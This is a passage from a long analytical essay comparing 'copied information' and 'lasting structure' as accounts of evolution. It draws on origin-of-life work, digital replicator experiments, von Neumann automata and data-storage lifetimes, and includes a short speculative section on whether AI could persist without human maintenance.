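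They suggest testing the law on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Sunlight breaks up methane in Titan's atmosphere, and products such as acetylene fall to the surface. If some of that acetylene turned into graphene, a sheet of carbon that holds hydrogen well, the stored hydrogen could help rebuild methane and so maintain the atmosphere. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for graphene. Finding it would be encouraging, but ordinary chemistry might produce graphene for other reasons. To support the law, researchers would have to show that graphene became common because it helped sustain the methane cycle.

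Others have already adopted the scheme. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* applies it inside the body and treats Darwinian selection as the special case in which systems can replicate themselves. It also warns that the word "function" may mislead in discussions of disease. A tumour that sustains itself is functional in this sense, even if it harms the patient.

### Whether reproduction is the transfer of information

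The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who shares Williams's view of genes, used a thought experiment to argue that reproduction is fundamentally a transfer of information. In it, a laboratory reads two people's genomes, shuffles the sequences on a computer much as the body does when making eggs and sperm, builds DNA from the result and uses it to create a child. Dennett thinks the two people are the child's parents. Since an information-processing device can replace part of normal reproduction, he concludes that normal reproduction must be an informational process too.

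Godfrey-Smith agrees that they are parents, and counts whoever provided the egg as a parent too. But he rejects the conclusion, because a task that people can do by processing information need not be an informational task. He reworks Dennett's example of a country that learns the design of an enemy submarine. A spy could send the blueprints in code, but he could also smuggle out one crucial part from which engineers can infer the rest, without sending any coded description. In the same way, a parent could in principle hand down samples of its proteins, from which the offspring makes more. All of these carry information in the weak sense that dark clouds carry information about rain, but clouds are still collections of water droplets.

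Godfrey-Smith is right about the logic, but Dennett's example still matters for the future because it suggests that a text and a machine can replace the DNA molecules that parents would otherwise supply. Adleman's smallpox file suggested the same. Laboratories have not replaced the egg, a working cell that came from another working cell, so the example gives some support to both the copied-information view and the lasting-structure view.

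The philosopher James Griesemer includes that material connection in his definition of reproduction. A "reproducer" develops, and its parts become parts of its offspring, which he calls material overlap. A dividing cell is a reproducer because its daughters are made from its own body. In his account, replicators are a specialised kind of reproducer in which a coding system has evolved. A diagram by Griesemer and William Wimsatt, shown in the Stanford Encyclopedia, puts copying on a separate branch, where properties pass on but parts do not. Copying a data file from one drive to another belongs on that branch.

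Godfrey-Smith objects that requiring material overlap is too strict, because a virus can serve as a template without giving its offspring any of its own matter. Griesemer replies that Godfrey-Smith reads too much into the requirement, and that his own main concern is that parents cause their offspring. This reply allows viruses to count as reproducing, but it also makes files harder to exclude, because a file helps to cause its copy through the drive that reads it.

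The philosopher John Wilkins makes a related argument about causes in *Thermodynamics, and the origin of replicators* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts. He argues that if replicators are abstract patterns, they can't do anything, just as the set of all bowling balls can't knock over pins and only a particular ball can. One reader replied that a bowling ball is a pattern too. When a chip breaks off, we say that the ball has become smaller, not that part of it is now on the floor, because the chip no longer belongs to the arrangement that made it a ball. This is a good reply, since both frames pick out patterns in matter. They differ over whether to follow one continuous arrangement or every arrangement of the same type.

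### How copying could have begun

If selection needs replicators, it cannot explain where the first replicator came from. Wilkins complains that this leaves the origin of copying to a "scientific miracle". RNA and DNA are fairly inert by themselves, and elaborate cellular machinery copies them. In *Selection without replicators*, Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave therefore propose that selection came before replicators. They start from networks of molecules that help to produce one another. Molecules that are more stable or take part in more reactions become a larger share of the mixture. Over time some kinds of molecule specialise, and those we call genes became unusually stable and involved in many reactions. On this account, "information" is a convenient description of these physical differences. Wilkins says in his blog post that the three meant to simulate the process but never did, so it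 remains an outline.

The botanist David Baum and the chemist Niles Lehman describe more specifically how heredity could work without genes. In *Life's Late Digital Revolution and Why It Matters* (2017), they argue that inheritance was analog before it was digital. An early cell would have contained a set of chemicals that together turned food into more of themselves. When the cell divided, each daughter received roughly the same mixture, so it behaved similarly. Occasionally a daughter received an unusual mixture that grew faster, and its descendants became more common. Living cells still inherit much of their chemistry this way, along with their DNA.

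Such inheritance works only if no essential chemical is too rare. Suppose a cell holds 10,000 molecules of a chemical and each goes at random to one of two daughters. Each daughter will typically get within about 1% of 5,000. But if the cell holds only four molecules, each daughter has a one-in-sixteen chance of getting none. If a hundred chemicals were that rare, a daughter would get at least one molecule of each only about once in 600 divisions. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger used similar reasoning to argue that organisms as complex as us need a more reliable way to store what they pass on. DNA solves the problem because a cell that has none of a protein can still make it when needed.

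Vera Vasas and colleagues raised a more serious difficulty when they found that chemical mixtures change too quickly from one generation to the next for selection to improve them step by step. Baum and Lehman reply that Vasas's team left out homeostasis, the tendency of a system to correct small disturbances. If a chemical runs low, the network makes more of it, and the mixture returns to its usual state. A large disturbance can push the network into a different stable state, which its descendants inherit, so the change acts as a mutation.

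The reply is plausible, but it also shows why digital heredity was such an advance. A network with five stable states has only five variants for selection to act on, whereas an RNA strand of 100 letters has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. Baum and Lehman accept that systems with digital heredity evolve far better, but they argue that it came later, because template copying of RNA is too complicated to have arisen except in a system that was already evolving. If they are right, copied information began as an improvement to a structure that could already maintain itself and divide.

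Bourrat ran simulations that start with 5,000 individuals that can only survive or vanish. Each has a fixed chance of surviving every round, somewhere between 0 and 99%. If nothing else happens, the population eventually dies out. The expected number left after 100 rounds is only about 18, but selection will have raised the population's average chance of surviving the next round from under 50% to about 98%.

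He then adds one individual that can produce others. If its offspring can't do the same, it only delays the population's end, until about round 700 in the run he reports. If up to a fifth of the offspring inherit the ability, the population crashes for about 15 rounds and then recovers fully by about the hundredth. Yet the best survivors level off at about 5% of the total, because each newcomer's chance of survival is random. When offspring also inherit their parent's chance of survival, the best survivors quickly take over.

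In another model, small mutations raise or lower both the share of offspring that can reproduce and the accuracy with which they inherit that ability. Both rise above 99%, and after roughly 100,000 rounds almost every individual can reproduce. Bourrat concludes that selection can produce accurate inheritance, so selection cannot have needed it from the start.

The models support that conclusion, but they don't show how a thing that merely lasts could turn into one that reproduces. Bourrat adds the first reproducer to the model himself, and gives it the best chance of survival and the highest fertility that his rules allow. He explains how copying could improve once something had begun to multiply, but he has to rely on chemistry of the kind Baum and Lehman describe to explain how multiplication began.

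### Whether survival alone can build anything new

Bourrat's first model, like the earlier example of the granite and shale hills, also illustrates the main objection to the structure frame, which is that survival only sorts what already exists. Suppose there are 1,000 objects of each of two kinds, and that each year 1% of one kind and 2% of the other disappear. After a century, about 366 of the more durable kind and 133 of the other are left. The durable share has risen from 50% to 73%, but the total has fallen from 2,000 to about 500. Now suppose there is also a single copier whose descendants increase by 1% a year.

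| | At the start | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects lost at 1% a year | 1,000 | 366 | Probably none |
| Objects lost at 2% a year | 1,000 | 133 | Almost certainly none |
| One copier and its descendants, growing at 1% a year | 1 | About 3 | About 21,000 |

The copier's advantage is not yet visible after a century. After 1,000 years, there is only about a 4% chance that even one of the durable objects remains. Copiers can't grow at 1% a year for ever, because they run out of materials, but unlike the durable objects they can replace their losses.

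Another part of the objection is that copying makes it much easier to combine improvements. Suppose an arrangement needs three changes, and each change happens to one object in a thousand during its existence. Among objects that never reproduce, only one in a billion will acquire all three. A population of a thousand copiers will produce the first change about once a generation. If that change is useful by itself, copiers that have it will eventually fill the population, and then any of the thousand can acquire the second. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection is creative because it changes the background against which new mutations occur. Bourrat agrees that complex adaptations are nearly impossible among things that merely survive, though luck or an enormous population could in principle produce one.

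Defenders of the structure frame can point out that most interesting structures repair themselves. If repair cut the yearly loss of the durable objects from 1% to 0.1%, about 368 of the 1,000 would still exist after 1,000 years. This answers the objection that a persisting population must soon vanish, but it doesn't explain where the ability to repair came from. In animals and plants, that ability evolved over many generations of reproduction. Repair also tends to restore an earlier condition, which helps a structure last but doesn't produce anything new.

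Recruitment is a better answer to the objection. A persisting system can improve without having offspring by taking in parts that evolved elsewhere, as the nitrogen cycle takes in new microbes. Firms and cities do the same with people, tools and methods, and a firm with several products can lose one and learn from the failure. So the objection doesn't apply to structures that exchange their parts. But the parts still have to come from somewhere, which means that some of them must reproduce or someone must design them. In Doolittle's example, viruses and plasmids that copy themselves built the parts, and survival only affected which biospheres kept them.

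Doolittle also argues that a system that lasts has more time to acquire changes that help it last longer. A hypothetical structure with a 1% yearly risk of destruction and a one in 10,000 yearly chance of gaining a useful change has about one chance in a million of gaining three such changes before it is destroyed. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, the chance would be about one in 1,300, so a tenfold increase in durability would make the three changes nearly 800 times as likely. If each change also reduced the risk, the chance would be higher still.

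This is a reason to think persistence can accumulate improvements, but the calculation leaves out harmful changes. Random alterations to a complex system are more likely to damage it than to help, and a longer life exposes it to more of them. A population of copiers can lose most of the individuals that carry a bad mutation and recover through those that don't, but a structure with no copies has to survive every harmful change, unless it can first test changes in a replaceable part.

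## The case that copied information is one kind of lasting structure

A population of copiers is also a structure that lasts. Its members keep dying, but new copies replace them, so copying maintains the population roughly as repair maintains a body. On this view, the two frames describe one process, and the information frame covers the structures that last because something copies them. Dawkins suggested this when he wrote that survival of the fittest is a special case of survival of the stable. Other scientists have tried to work out what kind of stability copying provides and what that stability depends on.

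### How a population outlasts its members

The chemist Addy Pross uses the term "dynamic kinetic stability" for the way a population lasts when its members form at least as fast as they disappear. In Antikythera's book chapter *Origins*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas explains the idea by comparing a stone sculpture, which every knock permanently damages, with a DNA sequence, which lasts as long as cells keep copying it.

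In a simple model, a molecule copies itself from some raw material. Each molecule makes *kM* copies a day, where *M* is the amount of material available and *k* measures how readily the molecule uses it. A fraction *g* of the molecules breaks up each day. The population grows while *kM* is greater than *g*, but growth uses up material until *kM* equals *g* and the population holds steady. A million molecules with an average life of one day can stay at a million for as long as fresh material arrives, even though after a year almost certainly none of the original molecules is left.

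When gains balance losses, the amount of material left is *g*/*k*. The same ratio decides which of two molecules wins if both need the same material:

| | Durable molecule | Fast copier |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made per molecule per day | 0.02*M* | 0.03*M* |
| Share lost per day | 10% | 30% |
| Daily growth with 30 units of material | +50% | +60% |
| Daily growth with 5 units of material | 0% | −15% |
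| Material left at balance (*g*/*k*) | 5 units | 10 units |

The fast copier spreads sooner while material is plentiful. But the durable molecule keeps growing until only five units of material are left, and at that level the fast copier dies out. Durability and copying speed are both part of the same ratio, so neither alone determines which molecule survives. This is a good reason to treat the two frames as one.

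The ratio also makes the idea testable, because a chemist can measure *k* and *g* separately for each of two molecules, predict the winner and then mix them. Without such measurements, the claim that stable things last is a tautology. Agüera y Arcas comes close to this tautology when he writes that "whatever is enduring … endures".

Pross links dynamic kinetic stability to the ordinary tendency of chemical systems to move toward more stable states. Agüera y Arcas calls Darwinian selection equivalent to the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that disorder increases in a closed system, once "stability" includes populations of replicators. That claim is too strong, because chemists can use free energy to compare any two states of a mixture, whereas *g*/*k* can be used to compare only replicators that live on the same material, which rules out comparing the stability of beetles and oaks.

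This kind of stability also ends when the supply of raw material does. Both molecules in the table then disappear, and the sculpture outlasts them. Storms need a constant supply too, which is why the law proposed by Wong and colleagues groups them with living things, but a storm leaves no copies that could inherit its changes.

### A description and the machine that reads it

A crystal can act as its own template, because more of the same material settles on its surface. A machine with internal parts can't do this and needs a description of itself. That seems to lead to an endless regress, since a complete description of the machine would have to include the description, and a description of that, and so on. The mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem before anyone knew the structure of DNA. His imaginary machine carries a tape of instructions and uses it in two different ways:

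1. Machine A reads the tape and builds what it describes, including a new machine A and a new machine B.
2. Machine B copies the tape symbol by symbol, without carrying out any of the instructions.
3. The parent gives the copied tape to the new machines.

The tape never has to describe itself, because machine B copies it whatever it contains. This arrangement also allows evolution, because a change to the tape alters the offspring and passes to later generations as long as both machines still work. The tape can describe extra parts that play no role in reproduction, so a machine can build something more complex than itself.

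Cells work similarly. DNA is the tape, the enzyme that copies DNA is machine B, and ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, are machine A. The tape and the machines depend on each other. DNA, as Wilkins pointed out, does little by itself. Human red blood cells, which lose their DNA as they mature, work for about four months but can't divide or replace their worn-out proteins. Adleman's smallpox file is also just a tape, and machines A and B would have to come from elsewhere.

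Von Neumann later designed a self-reproducing automaton on a grid of squares, each of which changes according to the state of its neighbours. Nobody ran it until 1994. According to Agüera y Arcas's Antikythera chapter, the machine occupies 6,329 squares, its tape is 145,315 squares long, and it takes 63 billion steps to reproduce. The tape is about 23 times as large as the machine that reads it and holds nearly all of the automaton's stored information, but it would do nothing without the machine.

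### Information that keeps itself in existence

The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto approach the same connection through constructor theory, which restates physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or a factory robot. They treat knowledge as information that acts as a constructor and tends to keep itself in existence, so knowledge can exist without anyone knowing it.

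A gene for camouflage is an example of knowledge, defined as information that helps to keep itself in existence. The gene helps to build a moth that birds overlook, and the surviving moth passes it on. Random digits on a disk may last just as long, but they do nothing to cause this, so they are information but not knowledge. The definition draws on both frames because it applies to a pattern that stays the same and counts it as knowledge for what it does to remain in existence.

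In her 2015 paper on the constructor theory of life, Marletto asked what the laws of physics must allow if living things are to reproduce accurately under laws that contain no design for them. She concluded that the laws must allow digital information. A copier can restore a slightly damaged digital symbol to the nearest permitted one, whereas small errors in a continuous quantity build up. She also concluded that an accurate replicator needs a "vehicle", and that together they form a self-reproducer. Von Neumann's tape needs its machines for much the same reason.

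The word "knowledge" can mislead here, because the information doesn't have to be true. A chain letter that promises good luck to anyone who copies it seems to qualify. Whether something counts also depends on its surroundings. The camouflage gene stops contributing to its own survival if soot darkens the trees where the moths rest. So the definition explains why some information lasts, but we can't use it to predict what will last without knowing a good deal about the environment.

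### How programs began to copy themselves

Pross's account applies once something can replicate. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, studied how replication might start, using short computer programs instead of molecules. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The programs use an extended version of Brainfuck, a very small programming language, in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeats three steps:

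1. It joins two randomly chosen programs end to end.
2. It runs the joined string as a single program, which may overwrite parts of itself.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup.

The computer never scores, adds or removes programs. A program spreads only if running it overwrites its partner with a copy of the program. To detect copying, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured how well the soup compresses, since a file full of repeated strings compresses much better than random bytes. In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing.

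They then tested whether luck at the start or random mutation could explain the result:

| Type of run | Length in epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with mutation | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random start, with mutation | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Random start plus one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |

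The short runs were long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread, so a lucky start explains few of the takeovers. Mutation isn't necessary either, although higher mutation rates generally made replicators appear sooner.

The handwritten replicator failed to take over in nearly four out of five runs. Half the time, a lone replicator is the second program in its pair, and its partner may overwrite it before it can act. A single copier is therefore quite fragile, and the stability that Pross describes belongs to a population already large enough to survive losing some copies.

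In one run, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave each of the soup's roughly eight million original bytes a label that was copied along with it. Without a takeover, the number of different labels slowly falls to about three million and stays there. In this run it collapsed, and copies of a few original bytes filled the soup. The first replicator couldn't tolerate zeros, which soon spread, and a different family of replicators took over. Even so, most bytes that had survived by being left alone disappeared once copying was common.

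Replicators also appeared in other languages, including the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. But they never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of program runs. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. When they added one of these replicators by hand, it often took over quickly.

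In SUBLEQ, a system that can carry out any computation, copying can be stable even though it has almost no chance of arising on its own. This counts against a broad claim in Nautilus' *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024), where Agüera y Arcas suggests that life arises wherever an environment supports computation and has a source of noise and enough time. The claim could still hold if copying in SUBLEQ only needs more time to arise, but it is very hard to test if "enough time" has no limit.

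### Finding a replicator and spreading it

Two years later, Agüera y Arcas and Luca Versari, who had also worked on the first study, reconsidered what the soup had shown with three new colleagues. The original method could detect replicators only after they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested individual programs instead, by running each one against random bytes and checking whether its copies could go on copying. They then compared interaction in the soup with simply generating programs at random:

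| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

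Interaction finds a replicator about six times faster than the simplest kind of guessing. But guessing is much faster if half of the bytes are instructions, and faster still if the value 64 is also common, because starting to write exactly one program's length away helps a program copy itself. The best guessing method needs about 53 times fewer programs than interaction. Knierim and colleagues put the advantage at 25 times, but that figure seems to compare programs with interactions, and each interaction produces two programs to test.

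The faster methods use what people know about the language, so they don't show that blind chance is better than interaction. But a simple rule like making half the bytes instructions requires very little of that knowledge. Knierim and colleagues compare it to a chemical soup already rich in the ingredients of life.

When they also cancelled interactions that combined previously copied pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. This weakens the argument in the Antikythera chapter that the first full replicators form when smaller pieces of self-copying code merge, and that such mergers matter more than mutation for evolutionary novelty. Mergers may still have been important in living things, as Knierim and colleagues believe, but the soup is no longer good evidence that replication has to start with a merger.

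Finding the first replicator is therefore a search problem, whereas its spread depends on stability. The soup improves on Bourrat's model, which had to be given its first reproducer by hand. However, the modified Brainfuck already has an instruction that copies one byte, and the program that emerges uses it in a loop to copy all of itself. So the experiments show how small-scale copying can grow into the copying of whole programs, but not how something that merely lasts could begin to copy.

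The soup also comes with a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out its programs' instructions. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with earlier work by Nils Barricelli, whose digital organisms followed rules that were themselves part of the system. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that in von Neumann's automaton, the machinery that builds the offspring is part of the replicator. A replicator in the soup never has to build or repair its interpreter, and it would vanish if someone switched off the computer.

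Most soup replicators do little except copy themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs also face mathematical problems, and those that solve them interact more often. Over a million epochs, replication and problem-solving consistently emerged together from random bytes. Programs that couldn't replicate disappeared, however well they solved the problems. These programs are closer to living things, whose genes do more than copy themselves, but the researchers chose the problems and the reward.

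### Finding heredity without a list of genes

In all these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which objects might carry information. Van der Wijngaart (2024), in *Where are the bits in atoms?*, asks whether we could identify hereditary information from a record of physical events alone. The record would include which structures existed and which helped to cause which others, but not which of them were genes, programs or organisms. He calls this the inverse-heredity problem.

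The eighth version of his paper represents the record as a graph. Each node is one physical structure over a period of time, with a label for its type, and arrows run from causes to effects. A group of types counts as hereditary information if it meets four conditions, which we can illustrate with a recipe:

- Replication: a structure helps to produce another of the same type. One cook teaches the recipe to another, and both now know it.
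- Variation: one type gives rise to another that also replicates. The second cook changes the recipe and teaches the new version.
- Translation: the variants produce different results through the same machinery. In the same kitchen, the two recipes make different dishes.
- Continuing lineage: the copies become originals for further copies. A pupil goes on to teach someone else.

Translation corresponds roughly to von Neumann's machine A, and replication to machine B. The graph contains only structures and causes, so information is a role that some structures play. If the method works, it makes precise the claim that copied information is one kind of lasting structure.

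Van der Wijngaart's conditions also exclude some things that biologists regard as heredity. A dividing droplet that passes on its mixture of chemicals, as in Baum and Lehman's account of early life, has no separate description for machinery to read. Some single-celled organisms inherit their surface pattern directly from the parent's surface. When experimenters reversed parts of the pattern, the change persisted for many generations without a corresponding genetic change. Even RNA molecules that differ only in how fast they replicate fail the translation condition. Van der Wijngaart leaves open whether his conditions are too strict or these are cases of heredity without information. On the second view, information would be a late development within heredity, as Baum and Lehman also think.

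To test the method, he wrote a small simulator modelled on Avida, a program in which pieces of computer code copy themselves, mutate and take over one another's space. His world had 36 cells, each with room for one digital organism. He hid the simulator's own list of organisms, births and mutations, and built a graph of about 850,000 nodes for each run from the remaining record. After developing the method on a few runs, he fixed his procedure and five predictions, then tested them on 40 new runs. In one run the first organism died without dividing, leaving 39 runs with births.

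The search found a candidate family of three to nine instruction types in all 39, and the family in each real record was larger than in any of 20 versions with randomly reassigned labels. In another test, van der Wijngaart replaced a newborn organism's program with another organism's and predicted that its time to first division would follow the new program. It did so in 29,250 of the 29,321 swaps with a clear outcome (99.76%).

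Yet the test as a whole failed under his own rules. One prediction was that the organisms and hereditary programs the method identified would match the hidden answer key in every run, but they matched in only 37 of 39. In each of the other two runs, the method identified one hereditary program that was missing from the key. The key omitted both because it took a program's effects only from organisms that had made no copying errors before their first division, and neither program had any such organisms. The simulator's raw record agreed with the method.

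The answer key therefore seems to have been wrong, and correcting it would make all 39 runs match. Van der Wijngaart reports this but rightly keeps the verdict, because a prediction fixed in advance loses its value if its author can change it after seeing the results. The theory should instead be tested again on new runs with a corrected key. The failure alone is only weak evidence against the theory.

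More seriously, the test couldn't show whether the method rejects things that aren't hereditary information. Two runs raise some concern that it doesn't. In one development run, the first organism never divided, but the search still found a family of two instruction types inside it. That family disappeared when the search required more examples. In a run without mutation, the search found a family of three types, because the original program contained different instructions that could count as variants of one another.

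The swaps are good evidence that programs affect when organisms divide, but van der Wijngaart had chosen in advance to look at programs and division times. He acknowledges that a better test would mix known cases of hereditary information with convincing imitations and see whether the method can separate them. Nobody has yet tried the method on a chemical system, a real cultural record or even Avida itself.

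### Whether the synthesis helps to predict anything

The synthesis gives forecasters a better account of what lasts, which is a description together with whatever reads it, copies it and rebuilds the machinery. The weights of an AI model, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves, resemble von Neumann's tape, and copying them doesn't build computers. If a tenth of the world's computers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would be left after ten years and one in 200 after fifty, however many copies of the weights they held. So AI would still need Brazma's repair robots before it could exist without people.

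Defenders of the structure frame could reach that conclusion without the synthesis. The synthesis adds that, although people and institutions may be good at maintaining themselves, this won't protect them indefinitely from competitors that can also maintain themselves and are better at copying their own improvements. In Pross's terms, the outcome depends on how each side's losses compare with its replacements when both draw on the same energy and materials.

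We can't tell from the synthesis which side would win. People who maintain machines, machines that maintain themselves and a close partnership of the two could all be dynamically stable. Agüera y Arcas expects partnership. In the Antikythera chapter, he argues that self-copying code inside a larger replicator tends to become helpful to it, because destroying the host would destroy the code's own environment. He sees the Industrial Revolution as a similar merger, after which people depended on machines nearly as much as machines depended on people.

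But dependence gives a partner a reason to preserve the relationship only while no substitute is available. A virus that can infect a new host may survive the death of the old one, and a machine that robots could repair would no longer need human engineers. So the prediction of partnership depends on facts about the machines that the general theory doesn't include. To make a forecast, we would need to know how quickly particular media and machines fail, and how quickly and accurately something can replace them.

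## How long storage media last and what copying adds

Most digital media last for years or decades, while DNA can remain readable for far longer without care. But a digital file can easily outlast the disks and chips that hold it, because copying takes little effort and introduces almost no errors. How long a pattern survives depends on how soon each copy fails, how accurate new copies are, and whether anyone replaces the lost ones.

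### How long an untended copy lasts

The oldest RNA yet sequenced comes from woolly mammoth tissue that spent nearly 40,000 years in Siberian permafrost (Stockholm University, *The world’s oldest RNA extracted from woolly mammoth*, 2025). It shows signs of stress in the animal's muscles (Science News, *40,000-year-old woolly mammoth RNA offers a peek into its last moments*). DNA lasts longer. Kjær, Pedersen and colleagues set a record for the oldest DNA when they sequenced 2-million-year-old traces of mastodons, reindeer and geese from frozen sediment in Greenland (*A 2-million-year-old ecosystem in Greenland uncovered by environmental DNA*, 2022). Minerals had bound the DNA so tightly that the team failed for years to extract it (Wilke, *A Conversation with Karina Sand*, 2023).

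Disks and tapes have much shorter lives. The National Academies' *Current Data Storage Technologies* (2024) gives hard disks five to ten years and magnetic tape at least 30, if the temperature and humidity are right. Flash memory, used in USB sticks and solid-state drives, stores bits as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The industry standard requires a consumer drive to hold its data without power for one year at 30 °C and a business drive for three months at 40 °C (Hands, *Endurance of NVMe®, SAS, and SATA SSDs*, 2021).

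The most durable digital medium may be glass. Engineers at Microsoft store data as tiny marks made inside a glass plate with very short laser pulses. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Engineering* (2026), their tests suggest that the data could stay readable for 10,000 years at 290 °C, and probably longer at room temperature, but the estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion.

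The table also includes error rates from Gillings and colleagues, and disk, tape and flash densities from Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026, *Data Storage Trends*). Those densities have been converted to bits per square millimetre. The DNA density assumes a single layer of molecules lying side by side.

| Medium | How long an untended copy stays readable | Errors per copying | Bits per square millimetre | What reading requires |
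|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA | Record of nearly 40,000 years, frozen | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ per letter | Similar to DNA | A living cell or a sequencing machine |
| DNA | Record of about 2 million years, frozen | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ per letter | About 3 trillion | A living cell or a sequencing machine |
| Paper | Centuries; the oldest dated printed book is from 868 | No agreed figure; printing is more accurate than hand copying | Less than 1 | Light, eyesight and knowledge of the language |
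| Hard disk | 5 to 10 years | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ per bit, the range for digital copying in general | 3.3 billion | The drive's own motor and electronics, and a computer |
| Magnetic tape | At least 30 years in controlled conditions | As for hard disks | 31 million | A tape drive of a compatible generation |
| Flash memory | 3 months to 1 year, as a guaranteed minimum | At most 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁶ per bit read | 29 billion | Power and the drive's own controller |
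| Laser-written glass | An estimated 10,000 years or more | Depends on the error-correcting code | 2.7 billion, through 2 mm of glass | A microscope and decoding software |

Tape makes up for its low density with a much larger surface, about 1,000 times that of a disk platter in each cartridge.

These lifetimes measure different things. The figures for RNA and DNA are records, which depend on how many copies there were at the start. If a trillion identical molecules decayed with a half-life of 1,000 years, the last would disappear only after about 40,000 years, so a typical RNA molecule breaks down long before the record age. The flash figure is a minimum. Dell's support page *PowerEdge* explains that it applies to a drive that has used up its rated amount of writing, so most memory sticks last longer than the standard requires.

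### Why digital media are short-lived

Digital media are short-lived partly because few buyers will pay for durability. The National Academies point out that manufacturers could make hard disks last longer by packing the data less densely, but there is no market for such disks. Flash memory has also become less durable as it has become denser. As makers went from one bit per cell to four, the number of times a cell could be rewritten fell from about 100,000 to about 100.

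The storage engineer David Rosenthal says in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) that archives find it hard to justify paying more now to save money later. At 5% interest, a dollar saved in thirty years is worth only 23 cents today, so a cheap disk and a plan to copy it will often make more financial sense than an expensive medium that needs no copying.

Glass may change this, but probably not soon. Filling one 4.84-terabyte plate at the speed Microsoft reported would take almost a week. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes a newer version that uses the ordinary glass found in cookware and needs one camera to read it instead of three, but holds only 2 terabytes. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, says that the research ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.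 Lauhoff and Shahidi expect no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash within ten years. They work on IBM's tape systems, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but Rosenthal has made a similar argument since at least 2018.

### Media that outlast their readers

A pattern can become unreadable while its medium is still intact. Reading a Microsoft plate requires a microscope and machine-learning software that turns the images back into bits. Someone who found the plate in 10,000 years without that software would have to work out the code from scratch. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* proposes writing QR codes instead, which might at least be easier to recognise.

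Tape already has this problem. IDM's *LTO-10 Breaks the Mold* reports that the latest drives for LTO, the most widely used tape format, came out in 2025 and can't read the previous generation of tapes, which dates from 2020. Flash media have their reading electronics built in, and these are designed to work for years rather than decades. Tadic (2026), in *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements*, dates the four kinds of business storage on sale in March 2026 to between 1987 and 2003. The first magnetic disks and tapes for computers date from the 1950s, so no digital reading technology has yet lasted a century.

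DNA has an advantage as a storage medium because a dividing cell passes on the machinery that reads it. A cell might also copy synthetic DNA that encodes a film or a book, but recovering the film or book would still take a sequencing machine and the right decoding software.

### Whether a memory stick beats a living cell

Gillings and colleagues claim that a disk or USB stick preserves information more efficiently than cellular DNA, which needs more energy for upkeep. But this compares an unmaintained stick with a cell that is maintaining itself. A stick in a drawer uses no energy, and the charge that stores its data leaks away. Dry DNA also uses no energy, and it can stay intact at room temperature for thousands of years, according to the National Academies' *Future Data Storage Technologies* (2024).

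Whether a drive or an organism uses less energy to maintain each byte depends on the organism. Suppose a one-terabyte solid-state drive draws 30 watts for 1,000 seconds once a year to rewrite its data. It then uses 30,000 joules a year, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules per byte. A growing bacterium uses very roughly a trillionth of a watt, and its genome of 5 million base pairs is equivalent to 1.25 million bytes. It therefore uses about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per byte a year, over a thousand times less than the drive. A resting person uses about 100 watts, or 2 joules a year for each byte of the genome, nearly 70 million times more than the drive.

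The claim is right about a person's genome if we count it once, but wrong about a bacterium's. The energy an organism uses also keeps the rest of its body working, while the figure for the drive does not include the energy needed to manufacture it.

Digital media are far cheaper than DNA for storing new data. In 2022, making DNA to order cost more than $100,000 per gigabyte, and reading it back cost more than $500. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the 2025 price of a terabyte, a thousand times as much data, at about $2 on tape, $15 on disk and $66 on flash. Copying existing DNA is much cheaper than making it to order, because bacteria can replicate it for the price of the broth they grow in.

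### How long a copied pattern can be

If copying is too inaccurate, making more copies won't preserve a pattern. In the 1970s, the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit the length of any pattern that natural selection can preserve. This limit is called the error threshold. Suppose a correct pattern has *L* letters, each with a probability *u* of being miscopied, and makes *s* copies for every one that a faulty version makes.

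1. The chance that one letter comes out right is 1 − *u*, so the chance that all *L* do is (1 − *u*)ᴸ. For small *u* this is almost exactly e^(−*uL*).
2. For every copy that a faulty version makes, the correct pattern makes *s* copies, of which *s* × e^(−*uL*) are correct on average.
3. The correct pattern can hold its place only if that number is greater than 1, which means that e^(−*uL*) must be greater than 1/*s*.
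4. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *uL* < ln(*s*), so *L* must be less than ln(*s*)/*u*.

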